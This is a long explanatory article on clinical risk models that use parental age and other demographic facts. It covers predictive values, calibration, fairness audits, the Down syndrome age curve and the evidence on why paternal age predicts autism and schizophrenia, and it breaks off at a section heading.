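# Predicting disease from parental age and other demographic facts: proxies, fairness and stigma

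## How a clinical risk model uses facts about a person

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that turns facts about a person into an estimated probability of a disease. Doctors use the Framingham score to estimate the risk of heart disease, the Gail model for breast cancer and FRAX for fractures. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report such work. The facts that go into a model can be clinical, such as blood pressure, or demographic, such as age, sex, race, neighbourhood or parental age (the mother's or father's age at the child's birth). A mother's age affects the estimated chance that her child has Down syndrome, and models for autism have used the ages of both parents.

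Demographic facts such as parental age raise three questions when used to predict disease. The first is why the fact predicts the disease. A mother's age may predict a disease because ageing eggs cause it, or because older mothers differ from younger ones in income or find it easier to get a child diagnosed. The second is whether using the fact is fair to the people it describes, some of whom may get less care, or more tests, because of a trait they share with others. The third is how the resulting label affects people. A "high risk" label on a baby that is based partly on the mother's age can change how a clinic or a family regards both of them.

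### From facts to a flag

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) uses X for the contents of a medical record, A for a sensitive attribute (a fact such as race, sex or age on which people have suffered unjust treatment) and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is not. A risk model is a function h(X, A) that gives a value between 0 and 1 approximating p(Y = 1 | X, A), the share of people with the same recorded facts who have the disease. The facts that the function takes as inputs are its predictors. If the model gives a child a probability of 7%, about seven in a hundred children with the same recorded facts have the disease. A model with different predictors would group her with different children and could give her a different probability.

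Researchers build the function from records of people whose outcome they already know. An algorithm adjusts the function until its probabilities fit those outcomes, and the researchers then test it on records not used in the fitting. The recorded outcome, called the outcome label, is usually a diagnosis in a medical record. In *A Prediction Model of Autism Spectrum Diagnosis from Well-Baby Electronic Data*, Ben-Sasson, Guedalia and colleagues (2024) used files from Israel's well-baby clinics, which check children's development from birth to age six. They labelled 722 children as autistic from a diagnosis code and another 553 from the clinicians' written notes. They would have counted an autistic child as unaffected if the file had neither a diagnosis code nor a note indicating autism.

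To act on the probabilities, a clinic needs a threshold, the value at or above which the model flags a person, for example for referral to a specialist. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the choice of threshold with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant to help surgeons decide between a major and a conservative operation. A common threshold is 10%, at which surgeons accept up to nine unneeded major operations for each one that a patient needs. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range from 5% to 40%. More data would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how bad one kind of error is compared with the other.

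### Ten thousand children

Suppose a clinic runs a model over 10,000 children, of whom 200 have some condition. The base rate, meaning the share of the population with the disease, is 2%. The model's flags fall like this:

| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 1,960 | 2,110 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 7,840 | 7,890 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom the model flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. Specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it leaves unflagged, 7,840 of 9,800, or 80%. Both describe groups defined by outcome, which nobody knows at screening. The parents of a flagged child therefore need the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease. It is 150 of 2,110, about 7%, so thirteen in fourteen flagged children are unaffected. The flag is still somewhat informative,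 because an unflagged child's chance of having the disease is only 0.6%.

With p for the base rate, the general formula is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The PPV is low mainly because the base rate is low. There are 49 unaffected children for each affected one, so wrongly flagging 20% of the unaffected children produces far more false positives than there are true cases. If the base rate were 20%, as it might be in a specialist clinic, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 48%.

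The Israeli autism model is a real example with almost the same values as the invented one. Its sensitivity was 0.75 and its specificity 0.81, but only about 0.15% of the children in the data had a recorded diagnosis after the age of two. The model flagged 144,632 children, of whom 874 had that diagnosis, so its PPV was 0.6%. This is partly because Ben-Sasson and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity. Van Calster and colleagues reject this rule for medicine because it treats the two as equally important, which they almost never are.

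Rahman, Kodesh and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of newborns at risk for autism using electronic medical records*, give a starker example from screening for Down syndrome. About 1 in 1,200 women aged 20 to 30 has an affected pregnancy, so a test with sensitivity above 99% and specificity above 95% has a PPV of only 1.7%. Their own model predicts autism from the parents' medical records alone, with a reported PPV of 43%. However, the model's average sensitivity (30%), specificity (98%) and accuracy (96%) are consistent only if nearly 4% of the test records were affected, whereas 1.5% of the children in the data had autism. Perhaps each test record represented a couple, and many couples had several children. At a base rate of 1.5%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 20%.

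All of these numbers change with the threshold, but the AUC does not. It is the chance that a random affected person scores higher than a random unaffected one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The invented example contains 1.96 million such pairs (200 × 9,800). The flag alone ranks the affected child higher in 60% of them and lower in 5%. In the remaining 35%, both children have a flag or neither does, so their ranking depends on the underlying probabilities. The Israeli model, with its similar sensitivity and specificity, had an AUC of 0.86.

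The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, although hardly any patient would then reach a sensible threshold. The change would ruin the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. A model is calibrated on average for the 10,000 children if its probabilities add up to 200, the number who have the condition. It meets a stricter standard if 5% of the children with a predicted risk of 5% have the condition, and likewise for every other predicted risk. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, but 23% more women had malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

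A model that is well calibrated on average can also be wrong within groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 children have older mothers and 4% of these children are affected (80 cases), compared with 1.5% of the other 8,000 (120 cases). A model that gives every child a 2% risk predicts the correct total of 200 cases, but it predicts 40 instead of 80 among the children of older mothers and 160 instead of 120 among the rest. Adding the mother's age as a predictor would correct both errors.

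### Signs, history and demographic facts

Some predictors are early signs of the disease itself. Seven of the twenty most influential predictors in a representative run of the Israeli model were developmental milestones from the second year of life, such as using more than ten words, building a tower from cubes or giving a kiss. Others were facts about the child's body or history: an early birth, a caesarean delivery, an unusual head size or weight for height. The two demographic predictors were male sex and an older mother.

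A failed milestone is close to what a specialist will later diagnose, so a model that relies on it detects a condition already under way and has little information in the first year. Sex and parental age are available at birth and cost nothing to collect, but everyone in a group shares them, so sex alone cannot distinguish one boy from another. When Ben-Sasson and colleagues trained their model on boys only, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.82 and the sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.68. Some of the original accuracy evidently came from ranking boys above girls (boys made up 78% of the autistic children and 51% of the others), though the smaller training set may explain part of the drop. Rahman and colleagues built a model from parents' prescriptions, ages and social position, with no information about the child's development, and its average AUC was 0.71. The two studies drew on different populations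 and years, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.86 is only a rough guide to how much a child's own signs add.

Parental age is unusual among demographic facts because it describes someone other than the patient. Collins and colleagues define a predictor as a characteristic of an individual, such as age or blood pressure, or of a group, such as country. A mother's age belongs to a different individual, so a flag based on it is partly about her. The child never had any influence over her age at the birth, and she has none once the child exists.

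### Predicting a disease and causing it

A fact can help predict a disease without causing it. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, distinguish prediction, which maps some recorded features of the world to others, from causal inference, which concerns what would happen if the world were different. For example, an earlier hospital stay may predict death among patients with heart failure, but this doesn't mean that keeping patients out of hospital would save lives.

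In another example, an algorithm can predict infant deaths from pregnancy records without any knowledge of what causes what. It is harder to find out whether smoking in pregnancy raises the risk of death, because women who smoke also differ in diet, drinking and access to care, and the analyst must decide which differences to adjust for. Adjusting for birthweight can mislead. Low birthweight is associated with both smoking and death, but smoking itself lowers birthweight, and after the adjustment the small babies of smokers appear to die less often than the small babies of non-smokers. The usual explanation is that a small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to be small because of a more serious problem. The algorithm cannot detect this from the data, so the analyst has to know it already.

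Researchers often confuse prediction with causal explanation. In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) reviewed 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields and found this confusion in 46 of them. In 14 of the 47 studies that aimed to predict, researchers interpreted predictors as causes, often by suggesting that patients change them. Researchers who developed one dementia risk score concluded that a higher body mass index was protective. With parental age, the same mistake would be to conclude that having children younger would prevent autism because children of older fathers have autism more often. That may be true, but a risk model cannot establish it.

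Risk prediction can rely on cheap, easily measured surrogates for causes, as Schooling and Jones (2018) point out in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*. But predictors that are not causes may work less well in new settings, which is partly why Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, advise researchers to give priority to predictors with a proven or suspected causal role. If a mother's age predicted an autism diagnosis in one country only because older mothers there were richer and reached a specialist sooner, a model that relied on her age could fail in a country where every child gets an assessment.

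### Using an attribute to predict and using it to audit

A hospital can record a sensitive attribute without giving it to the model. A model is attribute-aware if it uses the attribute as a predictor and attribute-blind if its developers withheld it. Letting the people who check the model see the attribute is a separate decision, and they cannot audit the model by group without it.

The PREVENT equations, which the American Heart Association developed in 2023 to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease, use age and sex as predictors but not race. Race can still be used to check their accuracy. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the equations to 542,848 adults in a Southern Californian health system, followed them for up to ten years, and compared predicted with observed risk by self-reported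 race and ethnicity. The basic version overestimated cardiovascular disease by 18% among Asian adults and underestimated it by 16% among White adults. Among the Asian groups, the overestimate ranged from 4% in Southeast Asian adults other than Vietnamese to 39% in Korean adults. An audit of ranking alone would have missed these errors, because the equations ranked people about equally well in both broad groups, with a C index (a version of the AUC for events that happen over time) of 0.77 for Asian adults and 0.76 for White adults.

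A fuller version of the equations can also use two laboratory results and a deprivation score for the person's postcode. This version brought predictions for Asian adults to within 4% of the observed rate, but it underpredicted disease in White adults by 37%. Many laboratory values were missing, which may have affected these results. Ethnicity data were also incomplete, and the finer comparison excluded the 24% of Asian adults who had not given a specific ethnicity.

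*Monitoring fairness in machine learning models that predict patient mortality* (2024) describes the same arrangement in intensive care, where developers left race out of the training data and then compared the model's performance across races. Van Calster and colleagues also note that researchers can draw calibration plots for subgroups defined by a variable that isn't a predictor in the model. The same check works for parental age. Developers who leave the mother's age out of an autism model can still check its predictions separately for children of older and younger mothers, and find an error like the one in the invented example, where a flat 2% predicted only half the cases among children of older mothers. They can do this only if the clinic has kept the mother's date of birth.

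## Why parental age predicts disease

A mother's age predicts Down syndrome because eggs age, as researchers have suspected since the 1930s. Parental age also predicts autism and, less consistently, schizophrenia, but researchers disagree about why. Older parents pass on more new mutations. They also differ from younger parents in inherited traits, income and education, and any of these differences could produce the same association.

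### Down syndrome and ageing eggs

People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of chromosome 21. An egg should receive one chromosome from each of the mother's pairs, but sometimes a pair fails to separate and the egg receives both. If a sperm fertilises that egg, the embryo has three copies (a trisomy). A woman's eggs begin dividing before she is born, pause for decades and resume only around ovulation. Separation fails more often after a longer pause, probably because the proteins that hold paired chromosomes together deteriorate. Some trisomies come from the father, but *Associations of parental age with health and social factors in adult offspring* (Carslake, Tynelius and colleagues, 2017) cites a study that traced 88% of trisomies to the mother.

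Cuckle and Morris (2020), in *Maternal age in the epidemiology of common autosomal trisomies*, describe how the British geneticist Lionel Penrose discovered the age effect. Among 63 residents of an English institution who had Down syndrome, he found that the condition was associated with both parents' ages. Couples tend to be close in age, so either parent's age could have explained the association. Penrose then applied regression, which can separate the contributions of two related variables, to a larger population. He found that the mother's age had the primary effect and that the father's age had mostly been a proxy for it.

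It is hard to measure the risk at each age because many women end an affected pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis, and the share who do so varies with age. A register for England and Wales recorded 11,683 cases between 1989 and 1998, 45% of them diagnosed before birth. Researchers had to estimate how many of the terminated pregnancies would have ended in a live birth. They cut the number by 43% where the diagnosis came from chorionic villus sampling, an early test of placental tissue, and by 23% where it came from amniocentesis, a later test of the fluid around the fetus. They also added 6% to all cases for under-reporting. *Revised estimates of the maternal age specific live birth prevalence* (2002) gives the curve that they fitted:

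risk = 1 / (1 + exp(7.330 − 4.211 / (1 + exp(−0.282 × (age − 37.23)))))

The curve is S-shaped. It starts at about 1 in 1,500 for the youngest mothers, climbs fastest in the late thirties and early forties, and levels off towards 1 in 24.

| Mother's age at the birth | Risk that the baby has Down syndrome |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,478 |
| 25 | 1 in 1,341 |
| 30 | 1 in 940 |
| 35 | 1 in 354 |
| 40 | 1 in 86 |
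| 45 | 1 in 36 |

The risk rises smoothly through 35, the age at which many clinics start to call a pregnancy high-risk. The formula gives a risk of 1 in 457 at 34 and 1 in 268 at 36.

Cuckle and Morris compared this curve with 19 others from four meta-analyses and found little difference up to the age of 40, but at 50 the estimates ranged from 38.5 to 188 per 1,000 births. Few women give birth at that age, and some recorded ages may be wrong. Women who used a younger donor's egg would also distort the curve, because the risk depends on the age of the egg, which the mother's date of birth normally indicates. Cuckle and Morris doubt that donor eggs had much effect, since most of the births took place before 1990. They recommend a single figure of 34.1 per 1,000 for all mothers aged 45 or over.

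*Total and live birth prevalence of singleton pregnancies with Down's syndrome* (2026) reports the same pattern in Scotland from 2000 to 2021. Total birth prevalence was 1.9 times as high among mothers aged 30 to 34 as among those under 25, 5.4 times as high at 35 to 39 and 13.5 times as high at 40 and over. Some researchers have also reported ethnic differences in birth prevalence. These may come from biology, unequal use of screening or incomplete recording, so a worldwide analysis, *Chromosomal disorders*, applies the same age-related risks to every population.

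### How screening combines age with a test result

When clinics could estimate risk only from the mother's age, they offered diagnostic tests to older women. Later they added markers from blood samples and ultrasound scans, such as the amount of fluid at the back of the fetus's neck. None of these markers is decisive alone, so screening programmes combine them with age to calculate each woman's risk. They then offer a diagnostic test, which has its own costs and hazards, to women whose risk is high enough.

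The calculation uses odds. A risk of 1 in 354 means one affected pregnancy for every 353 unaffected ones, so the odds are 1 to 353. The marker results supply a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing those results in an affected pregnancy divided by the chance of seeing them in an unaffected one. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

Suppose two women, aged 25 and 35, have the same marker results, with a likelihood ratio of 5.

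| | Age 25 | Age 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from age alone | 1 in 1,341 | 1 in 354 |
| Odds before the test | 1 to 1,340 | 1 to 353 |
| Odds after multiplying by 5 | 5 to 1,340, or 1 to 268 | 5 to 353, or about 1 to 71 |
| Risk after the test | 1 in 269 | 1 in 72 |

If the clinic offers a diagnostic test at a risk of 1 in 150 or higher, only the older woman qualifies. The younger woman would need a likelihood ratio of 9 to reach that threshold, and the older woman only 2.4. Screening results can also matter more than age. If the older woman's results had a likelihood ratio of 0.2, her risk would fall to 1 in 1,766, below the younger woman's risk before screening.

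This arithmetic assumes that a marker result is equally informative at both ages. It also starts from the risk at birth, but screening takes place months earlier and many affected pregnancies miscarry in between. Cuckle and Morris report that an estimated 31% of affected pregnancies are lost after 11 to 13 weeks, when chorionic villus sampling is done, and 24% after 16 to 18 weeks, when amniocentesis is done. A birth risk of 1 in 354 at age 35 would therefore correspond to a risk of roughly 1 in 245 at 11 to 13 weeks. The correction is approximate because losses also increase with the mother's age.

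### How strongly parental age predicts autism and schizophrenia

Parental age is much more weakly associated with autism than with Down syndrome. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Grandparental and Parental Age at Childbirth With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, studied 1,476,783 children born in Denmark between 1990 and 2013, 27,616 of whom had an autism diagnosis by the end of 2017. They compared the odds of a diagnosis in each age band with the odds for parents aged 25 to 29, adjusting for the child's birth year and the mother's education, country of origin and number of previous births. An odds ratio of 1.22 means 22% higher odds.

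| Parent's age at the birth | Mother | Mother, also adjusted for father's age | Father | Father, also adjusted for mother's age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or under | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 20–24 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 25–29 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30–34 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 35–39 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| 40–44 | 1.56 (all 40 and over) | 1.31 (all 40 and over) | 1.35 | 1.27 |
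| 45–49 | | | 1.46 | 1.35 |
| 50 or over | | | 1.57 | 1.44 |

Adjusting for the other parent's age removes part of each parent's association, as with Penrose's families, but here neither parent's age accounts for all of it. The absolute differences are small. Among children of fathers aged 25 to 29, 1.90% had a diagnosis, compared with 2.34% for fathers aged 50 or over. Those raw shares give an odds ratio of 1.24, so the adjustments made the association stronger. Other characteristics of older fathers, or the years in which they had children, were masking part of it.

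Other estimates vary widely. A meta-analysis cited in *Advanced paternal age* found that autism risk rises by 21% for each ten years of the father's age. Another, cited in *Genetic and Epigenetic Etiology Underlying Autism Spectrum Disorder*, found a relative risk of 1.52 for mothers aged 35 or over and 0.76 for those under 20, compared with mothers aged 25 to 29. *Advanced Paternal Age and Future Generations* cites a much higher estimate from a cohort of about 130,000 births, in which the children of men over 40 were more than five times as likely to develop autism as those of men under 30. The Danish figures are more reliable because they come from about ten times as many births as this cohort.

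For schizophrenia, the same review cites relative risks of 2.02 for children of fathers aged 45 to 49 and 2.96 for children of fathers over 50, with wide confidence intervals (1.17 to 3.51 and 1.6 to 5.47). *Paternal age and 13 psychiatric disorders in the offspring*, a much larger Taiwanese study of 7.26 million people, also found that schizophrenia became steadily more common as the father's age rose above 25.

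Byars and Boomsma (2016), in *Opposite differential risks for autism and schizophrenia*, analysed 1.74 million Danish births. They found more autism among the children of older parents but no link between schizophrenia and the father's age. Many schizophrenic disorders were more common among the children of younger mothers. They suggest that earlier studies found otherwise because of small samples, short follow-up and too few adjustments. But the more than twenty variables they adjusted for included birth weight and length of pregnancy, and parental age may affect the child partly through these. Adjusting for them could remove some of the effect under study, much as adjusting for birth weight distorts the comparison between smokers' and non-smokers' babies.

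### New mutations in sperm

The best-known explanation for why a father's age predicts disease is that sperm accumulate copying errors. According to Carslake and colleagues, the cells that produce sperm divide about 30 times before puberty and about 23 times a year afterwards, whereas an egg cell goes through about 23 divisions in all. If a man reaches puberty at 13, his sperm have gone through about 300 divisions when he is 25 and 770 when he is 45. Each division can introduce a de novo mutation, a change in the child's DNA that is not in either parent's ordinary genome.

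Such mutations explain some rare diseases. Myhre syndrome, for example, results from a change in a single gene, *SMAD4*. *SMAD4 mutations causing Myhre syndrome are under positive selection* (2024) found that the fathers of 35 American patients were on average 37.3 years old when the patients were born, 6.3 years older than the national mean for the same years. Autism and schizophrenia, however, involve many genes and much inherited risk, so the existence of this mechanism does not show how much it contributes to them.

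Taylor, Debost and colleagues (2019), in *Paternal-age-related de novo mutations and risk for five disorders*, directly estimated how much new mutations contribute to the risk. They first counted new mutations that alter a protein in about 1,800 healthy brothers and sisters of autistic children, from families whose protein-coding DNA had been sequenced. The count rose by 3.1% for each year of the father's age. Their fitted curve, exp(−1.45 + 0.031 × age), gives an average of 0.51 such mutations in the child of a 25-year-old father and 0.95 in the child of a 45-year-old.

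Taylor and colleagues next estimated the effect of each extra mutation. Autistic children had 0.79 protein-altering mutations on average and the healthy siblings 0.65. After correcting for differences between sequencing methods, they calculated an odds ratio of 1.20 for each additional mutation. The extra 0.44 mutations expected with a father of 45 rather than 25 therefore multiply the risk by 1.20 to the power 0.44, or about 1.08. With unrounded inputs, they obtained 1.09 for both autism and schizophrenia, a 9% increase in risk. For intellectual disability, where affected children carry more mutations, the increase was 20%.

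They then checked these predictions against Danish registers, comparing children of fathers over 39 with children of fathers in their twenties. The hazard ratio for autism, which compares the rates of diagnosis over time, was 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.86). The two groups of fathers had average ages of 44.1 and 26.2, and for those ages the mutation model predicts an increase of only about 7%. A 68% increase would require the older fathers to pass on about 2.8 extra protein-altering mutations per child, but the curve predicts 0.4.

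The 68% figure probably overstates the father's own contribution, because Taylor and colleagues did not separate it from the mother's. (The parents' ages had a correlation of 0.72 in their sequencing data.) Gao and colleagues adjusted for the mother's age and estimated increases of 27% to 44% for fathers of 40 and over, which are still four to six times what the mutation model predicts.

Comparing disorders also suggests that mutations don't cause most of the age effect. If they did, the effect should be largest for intellectual disability, since the affected children have the most mutations, but in Denmark it was larger for autism. Mutations could, however, explain the associations seen in the population for two other disorders, congenital heart disease and epilepsy with developmental problems.

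Taylor and colleagues also cite a 2016 simulation study in which geneticists reached a similar conclusion. They built population-genetic models from measured mutation rates, disease prevalence and heritability. In these models, mutations in ageing sperm could account for little of the extra psychiatric risk, but a weak correlation between the age at which people have their first child and their inherited liability to mental illness reproduced the observed pattern.

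The estimate by Taylor and colleagues may be weakened by their assumption that mutations arising late in a man's life are no more harmful than earlier ones. Newer sequencing shows that some are. In *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk*, Neville, Neuser and colleagues (2026) sequenced the sperm of 127 men whose children had developmental disorders caused by new mutations. Some mutations help sperm-producing cells multiply, so a growing share of sperm carries them. An estimated 0.35% of sperm carried one of these "driver" mutations at age 30 and 2.0% at 60, nearly a sixfold rise. Ordinary mutations growing at 3.1% a year would rise about two and a half times over the same 30 years.

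Neville and colleagues estimated that driver mutations made up about 18% of the disease-causing burden in sperm, while other rare mutations that build up with age made up 74%. Accounting for driver mutations would raise the 9% estimate, though probably not enough to close the gap. The sequenced genes were mainly those that cause developmental disorders, so the figures do not apply directly to autism.

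The same work bears on whether a father's age is a good measure of his mutations. In 96 families, parental ages and technical factors explained 54.5% of the variation in the number of single-letter mutations in the children. Adding a direct measurement of the father's sperm raised this to only 56.3%. The fathers of affected children did not have more sperm mutations than other men of their age, apart from six who carried a harmful mutation that arose during their own embryonic development.

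### Epigenetic change

Ageing could also change the epigenetic marks in sperm or eggs without altering the DNA sequence. These marks are chemical attachments that help determine which genes a cell uses, and some may pass to the child. Researchers often propose this mechanism for autism, but there is little human evidence that distinguishes it from other mechanisms.

Gao and colleagues studied whether a grandparent's age might affect the egg or sperm cells of the child who later became a parent, and so affect the grandchildren. In the clearest association, autism was more common among children whose maternal grandmothers had given birth to the mother at 19 or younger, with an odds ratio of 1.68, or 1.56 after adjustment for the grandfather's age. Accumulated mutations cannot easily explain this, because young grandparents have fewer of them. An epigenetic effect could explain it, but so could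 the poverty or disrupted schooling that often goes with teenage motherhood. Adjusting for the grandmother's education accounts for these only in part.

In Denmark, there was no clear association with old maternal grandparents and only a weak one with old paternal grandparents. In Taiwan, however, autism and schizophrenia both rose steadily with the paternal grandfather's age. Until studies agree on the pattern, it offers little support for any particular mechanism.

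### Inherited liability and late parenthood

Much of the inherited risk of autism and schizophrenia comes from common genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. A person can carry many of them without having the disorder. If such people find partners later or postpone having children, their children will have a higher risk for reasons unrelated to ageing. A man who carries many of these variants and has a child at 45 would have passed on the same inherited risk at 25, so advice to have children earlier would not lower the child's risk.

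The simulations described above support this explanation. Kornerup, Nybo Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Social, demographic and health characteristics of men fathering children at different ages*, followed 1.87 million Danish men from 2011 to 2015. Older men with a past diagnosis of depression fathered children at higher rates than other men of their age. Men with a diagnosis of schizophrenia or a related disorder had higher rates when young, which is the opposite of the pattern this explanation requires. No man over 40 with a diagnosis in the autism group fathered a child, though hardly any men of that age had such a diagnosis.

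These findings concern diagnosed illness, but the explanation mostly concerns people with some liability and no diagnosis. Gao and colleagues adjusted for the parents' own psychiatric diagnoses, and the results for autism did not change. This is only weak evidence against the explanation for the same reason, because a register of diagnoses would miss a father who had such traits but never saw a psychiatrist.

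### The resources of older parents

Older parents tend to have more money, education and experience. Carslake and colleagues studied up to 3.65 million people in Sweden and found that those with older mothers were taller, scored higher on intelligence tests, reached higher social positions and smoked less, but also had higher blood pressure. Most of the associations with the father's age were much weaker once the researchers adjusted for the mother's age.

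Parents' resources can strengthen or weaken the association between parental age and disease. Wealthier parents may obtain a diagnosis more easily, which would make a disorder look more common among their children. They can also protect a child from the consequences of a biological risk, which would make the risk hard to see. In *The effect of paternal age on offspring intelligence and personality* (2014), older fathers at first appeared to have more intelligent children. After the researchers accounted for the parents' own intelligence, the association was slightly negative and no longer statistically significant.

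Late fathers come from both ends of society. Kornerup and colleagues found that Danish men aged 55 to 65 with a master's degree or doctorate fathered children at nearly twice the rate of men with a bachelor's degree. Older men in the lowest tenth of incomes, and unemployed men, also had higher rates than their peers. Adjusting for average income or education would therefore not fully account for late fathers' social backgrounds.

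The age gap between parents may be a proxy of this kind. *Autism risk associated with parental age and with increasing difference in age* (2016), which covers 5.77 million children in five countries, reports a higher autism risk where the parents' ages differed widely. Karolinska Institutet (2015) described both this result and the effect of the mother's age as unexplained. In HealthDay's *Parents' Age May Be Factor in Child's Autism Risk*, the psychiatrist Glen Elliott argued that the gap almost certainly stands in for some other factor. Sven Sandin, one of the study's researchers, said they could not entirely rule out socioeconomic status.

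### Comparing brothers and sisters

If inherited liability or family wealth produces the association, it should weaken when researchers compare children of the same father. If ageing itself is harmful, the later-born children should still have a higher risk. Brian D'Onofrio and colleagues made this comparison in 2014 using records of all 2,615,081 people born in Sweden between 1973 and 2001.

In the whole population, children of older fathers had more autism, psychosis and bipolar disorder. They had less attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), less substance abuse, fewer suicide attempts and fewer failing grades. Between siblings, all of these outcomes were more common among the children of older fathers. Ramasamy and Lipshultz, in *Mixed associations observed between advanced paternal age and psychiatric morbidity in offspring*, list the sibling estimates for fathers aged 45 and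 over compared with fathers aged 20 to 24:

| Outcome | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Autism | 3.45 (1.62–7.33) |
| ADHD | 13.13 (6.85–25.16) |
| Psychosis | 2.07 (1.35–3.20) |
| Bipolar disorder | 24.70 (12.12–50.31) |
| Suicide attempt | 2.72 (2.08–3.56) |
| Substance use problem | 2.44 (1.98–2.99) |
| Failing a grade | 1.59 (1.37–1.85) |

The first six are hazard ratios and the last is an odds ratio.

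Social advantage can cause a reversal like this. Suppose that 15% of children in poorer families and 5% in richer families fail a grade when the father is young, and that an older father raises each figure by 40%, to 21% and 7%. Suppose also that 40% of young fathers are rich, compared with 90% of older ones. Then 11% of all children of young fathers will fail a grade (0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5), but only 8.4% of all children of older fathers will (0.1 × 21 + 0.9 × 7). Having an older father looks protective in the population as a whole, although it raises the risk in both income groups. A risk model without income data would correctly give the children of older fathers a lower probability of failing, even though waiting to have children does not lower the risk.

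The sibling results seem to favour a direct effect of ageing, but a man's later children also differ from his earlier ones in birth order, and they may have a different mother or be born into different circumstances. D'Onofrio's team addressed birth order by also comparing cousins, including pairs of first-borns (Karolinska Institutet, *Children with old fathers more likely to have psychiatric disorder*, 2014). But Ramasamy and Lipshultz warn that factors siblings do not share can severely bias the estimates.

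Calendar time is harder to deal with. Carslake and colleagues explain that within a family, each extra year of the father's age is also one more year on the calendar, so no adjustment can separate the two. In their Swedish data, average diastolic blood pressure followed a U-shaped trend over the study period, and the association between parental age and blood pressure among siblings changed direction between births before and after the end of 1969. The sibling association mostly reflected the national trend.

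The same problem could affect the psychiatric results, since autism diagnoses have become much more common over the decades. If a man had one child at 24 and another at 45, both between 1973 and 2001, the first was born by 1980 and the second no earlier than 1994. The two grew up under different diagnostic practices, and the younger was at most 15 when the follow-up ended in 2009. Few families can have had such a gap, so the estimates must also draw on chains of smaller differences in the father's age, each of which is equally a difference in birth year. The ratios of 13 for ADHD and 25 for bipolar disorder are therefore poor guides to the size of any biological effect.

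In the full Taiwanese cohort, the risks of ADHD, substance use and suicide all rose with the father's age above 25. Comparisons among 5.57 million people with siblings gave similar estimates, with no such reversal. This fits a direct effect of ageing, although these sibling comparisons have the same problem with calendar time. The Danish results are more like the Swedish ones. *Parental Age and Differential Estimates of Risk for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* covers 1.49 million Danish births, among which ADHD was more common in the children of younger parents. A model trained on the Danish records would tend to lower a child's estimated risk of ADHD if the father was older, which would be the wrong adjustment in Taiwan.

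## Disease models that use parental age, and what it adds

In Denmark, mothers aged 40 or over had 56% higher odds of having an autistic child than mothers aged 25 to 29. But few mothers are that old, and most of their children are not autistic, so a mother's age may do little to help a risk model distinguish autistic children from others. How much it adds also depends on which other predictors the model already has.

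### What the mother's age can do alone

In the Israeli well-baby records, the mothers of autistic children were 31.4 years old at the birth on average, and the mothers of the other children 30.0. Ages in both groups had a standard deviation of about 5.7 years, so the groups overlap almost completely. Ben-Sasson and colleagues report a standardised difference, d, of 0.24, which is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. If the ages in each group follow a normal curve with the same spread, d determines the AUC:

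AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula comes from picking one autistic child and one other child at random and subtracting the second mother's age from the first's. The difference averages d standard deviations of maternal age, and because the two ages are independent, its own standard deviation is √2 times that of either age. The AUC is the chance that the difference is above zero. For d = 0.24, it is Φ(0.17), or 0.57, which is not much better than guessing.

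The mother's age was slightly less informative in Korea. *Sex‐Based Differences in Prenatal and Perinatal Predictors of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) followed 75,105 first-born children from 2007 to 2021, of whom 777 received an autism diagnosis. The mothers' average ages in the two groups were 30.0 and 29.4, with a standard deviation of 3.1 years, which gives an AUC of 0.55.

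The mother's age is far more useful for predicting Down syndrome. If mothers' ages follow a normal curve with the Israeli average and spread, weighting each age by the risk curve fitted to the England and Wales register gives an AUC of about 0.78.

Studies of women who have had a diagnostic test give much lower AUCs for the mother's age. *The Association between Serum Biochemical Markers and Early Amniocentesis*, which covers 1,987 Iranian women, reports an AUC of 0.54. *Applying machine learning in screening for Down Syndrome in both trimesters* (Do, Allison and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 7,076 women who had amniocentesis at a hospital in Hanoi. The women's average age was 32.5 in affected pregnancies and 30.7 in the others, which implies an AUC of about 0.58. Selection probably explains these low values, because younger women usually have amniocentesis after an abnormal blood test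 or scan, so those in these samples have a higher risk than most women their age.

### Predicting autism from the parents' records

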